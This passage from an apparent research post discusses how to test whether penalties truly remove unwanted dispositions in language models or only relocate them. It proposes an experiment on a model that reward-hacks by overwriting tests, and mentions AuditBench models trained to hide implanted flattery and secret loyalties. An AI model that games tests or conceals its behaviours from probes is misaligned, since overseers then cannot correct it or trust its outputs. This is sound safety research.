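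The learning rate can also change the test's result. According to *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), some unlearning methods slowed relearning only at smaller learning rates. A fair test should therefore try several rates and judge by the fastest recovery.

Finally, the timing of the test matters. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French before step 100, but at that point it could still relearn French immediately. Its representations of French deteriorated only later, and relearning then became much harder.

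In a simpler artificial grammar, the time to suppress the behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time to lose the representation was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a third would make suppressing the behaviour take three times as long and losing the representation nine times as long. Two penalties tested after the same number of training steps could therefore appear to differ only because one used a higher learning rate.

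### Comparing internals before and after

The tests above require someone to choose a concept or behaviour first. Comparing the two networks directly can reveal changes that nobody expected. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) took the average difference between the original and fine-tuned activations on the first five tokens of random web text. In 33 fine-tuned models, these differences often revealed the topic of the training data. An agent that was given these differences identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models.

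Much of this readability came from the narrowness of the data, and mixing in unrelated text mostly removed it. A faint trace is therefore weak evidence that little has changed. The size of a difference can also mislead. Kaleem tested a rule that counts a change as specific to the forgotten facts if activations on them move at least 1.5 times as far as activations on other facts. LEACE failed this test in GPT-2, although a linear probe could no longer read the cities afterward. A Qwen3 model passed, although its frozen layers still encoded the cities.

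### What would each outcome look like?

In the table, "control" means an equally capable model that never had the disposition. A changed belief means the model now treats the behaviour as acceptable.

| Test | Removal | Relocation to other directions | Relocation to other inputs | Changed belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on familiar inputs | Like the control | Reduced, or fully back | Like the control | Often still present |
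| Behaviour on new inputs | Like the control | Similar to familiar inputs | Above the control when a cue is present | Often still present |
| Held-out probe, identical text | Any result | Falls less than the penalized probe | High on text with the cue | Falls, even at layers nobody penalized |
| Retrained probe | Any result | High, along a new direction | High on text with the cue | High for the behaviour itself, low for deception in general |
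| Adding the direction back | Same amount needed as in the control | Newly found directions work better than in the control | Less needed than in the control, especially with the cue | No clear prediction |
| Relearning | As slow as the control | Faster | Faster | Faster, if the behaviour had stopped |
| Internals before and after | Become more like the control's | New features drive the behaviour | Old features remain active with the cue | The behaviour separates from other deception |
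| Questions about the behaviour | Answers like the control's | Little change | Little change | More answers call it acceptable |

These are expected patterns that haven't been confirmed, and one model could fit several columns. Almost any probe result is compatible with removal, so evidence for removal has to come mainly from behaviour and relearning.

### What have studies already covered?

No published study seems to have run all of these tests on matched internal and output penalties. Libon and colleagues came close for penalties in the loss, comparing their probe penalty with DPO. For each method, they chose the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the original model's ability. This matches the models on ability but not on suppression, so a difference in later tests could just mean that one penalty had worked better.

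Wehner and Fritz tested held-out and retrained probes, but with only one seed. For penalties in the reward, Wong and colleagues measured drift over ten seeds and included a control without the loophole. Most of the missing tests could be run on their coding task.

### A full experiment

The proposed experiment uses that task and the same model, Qwen3-4B. Researchers can open or close the task's loophole without changing the problems, so the same behaviour, overwriting the tests, earns reward only when the loophole is open.

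First, train the model with the loophole open until it overwrites the tests on most problems. Every penalized model starts from this point and sees the same problems in the same order. The never-trained control has the same total amount of training, but with the loophole closed throughout. All models continue ordinary RL while one of four penalties applies:

| | Internal penalty | Output penalty |
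|---|---|---|
| In the loss | Probe's score on stored hacks, with the gradient flowing through the probe | Probability of the same stored hacks |
| In the reward | The same probe's score on new answers | A text classifier's score on new answers |

The probe and the classifier learn from the same labelled answers, and their thresholds give them similar rates of missed hacks and false alarms. Otherwise, any difference in results might only reflect one detector being more accurate than the other.

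The experiment tests each of the four penalties with the loophole open and with it closed, which makes eight arms. Four more arms serve as references. One is the never-trained control. Two continue training without a penalty, one with the loophole open and one with it closed, to show what further training does by itself. In the fourth, only the upper layers learn to stop hacking, like the model with frozen layers in Kaleem's experiment. If a test can't distinguish this last arm from the control, the test's results shouldn't count as evidence of removal. With ten seeds per arm, the experiment needs 120 runs.

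To match the arms, researchers take the first checkpoint at which hacking on familiar problems falls below a threshold such as 2% and the share of problems solved honestly is within two points of the control. Some runs may never meet both conditions. In Kaleem's experiment, gradient difference never reached the required combination of forgetting and general ability in either model. Such runs should stay in the results, because discarding those that still hack could hide the clearest cases of relocation. In the two-number model, a disposition that relocates completely to another direction brings the behaviour back. Testing again at a fixed later step would catch dispositions that return with more training.

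Before the first run, the researchers write down the new inputs, the held-out probes, how much of each direction to add and the rules for relearning. They don't use these tests to choose a penalty's weight or decide when to stop training. They test relearning in two ways. In the first, they reopen the loophole without a penalty and measure how soon the model rediscovers the hack. But a model that never tries a hack can't be rewarded for it, so it may be slow to rediscover the hack even if it still has the ability. In the second, they therefore fine-tune the model on a few stored hacks.

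If the two-number model's predictions are right, output penalties should leave a larger gap between new and familiar inputs, and internal penalties should leave more directions that can still drive the behaviour. Both effects should be larger when the loophole is open. If the matched arms relearn equally fast and show the same gaps, the choice between internal and output penalties matters little, at least for this behaviour.

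Researchers could extend the experiment to other dispositions with AuditBench, a set of 56 models that cover 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties. The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and Sheshadri and colleagues also released variants of the smaller Qwen 3 14B. The original models, which were never trained to have these behaviours, can serve as controls. But fine-tuning added the behaviours after the original training, so they may be easier to remove than tendencies learned during it. The developers also trained the models not to admit their behaviours, so asking the models about them would be a poor test of whether their beliefs had changed.

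### How many responses are needed?

Low rates require large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% level (two-sided), with independent responses, each arm needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

In Deng and colleagues' experiment, Gemma-2-2B switched to Chinese in 0.67% of answers with the token penalty and 0.42% with the feature penalty. Telling these rates apart takes about 13,600 responses per arm. Qwen3-8B's rates were closer, at 0.70% and 0.66%, so telling them apart takes about 660,000 responses per arm, or 24 times as many as Deng and colleagues collected.

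But responses are rarely independent. Deng and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question, and switching is more common on some questions than others. If $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question, the required number of responses is multiplied by $1+7\rho$. At $\rho=0.1$, the first comparison needs about 23,000 responses, which their 27,568 would cover, but above roughly $\rho=0.15$ it needs more than they have.

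Rare behaviour on new inputs raises the same problem. After Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned their GPT-4o models on 10,000 harmless examples, 0.41% of answers were misaligned with a coding cue and about a tenth as many without it. The formula gives a sample size of about 2,600 responses per condition, close to the 2,400 they sampled. But a sample of that size contains only about ten misaligned answers with the cue and one without it, and in the model they examined more closely, most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. Even if a test finds no misaligned answers in 800, the true rate could still be nearly 0.4% at the 95% confidence level.

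Testing on inputs that bring out the behaviour more often requires far fewer samples. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 2% rate, for example, takes only about 600 independent responses per arm.

These figures apply to two particular trained models. To compare two penalties, researchers must also allow for differences between training runs. Suppose the true rates are again 0.67% and 0.42% on average, but vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Each penalty then needs at least six training runs, however many responses researchers collect per run.
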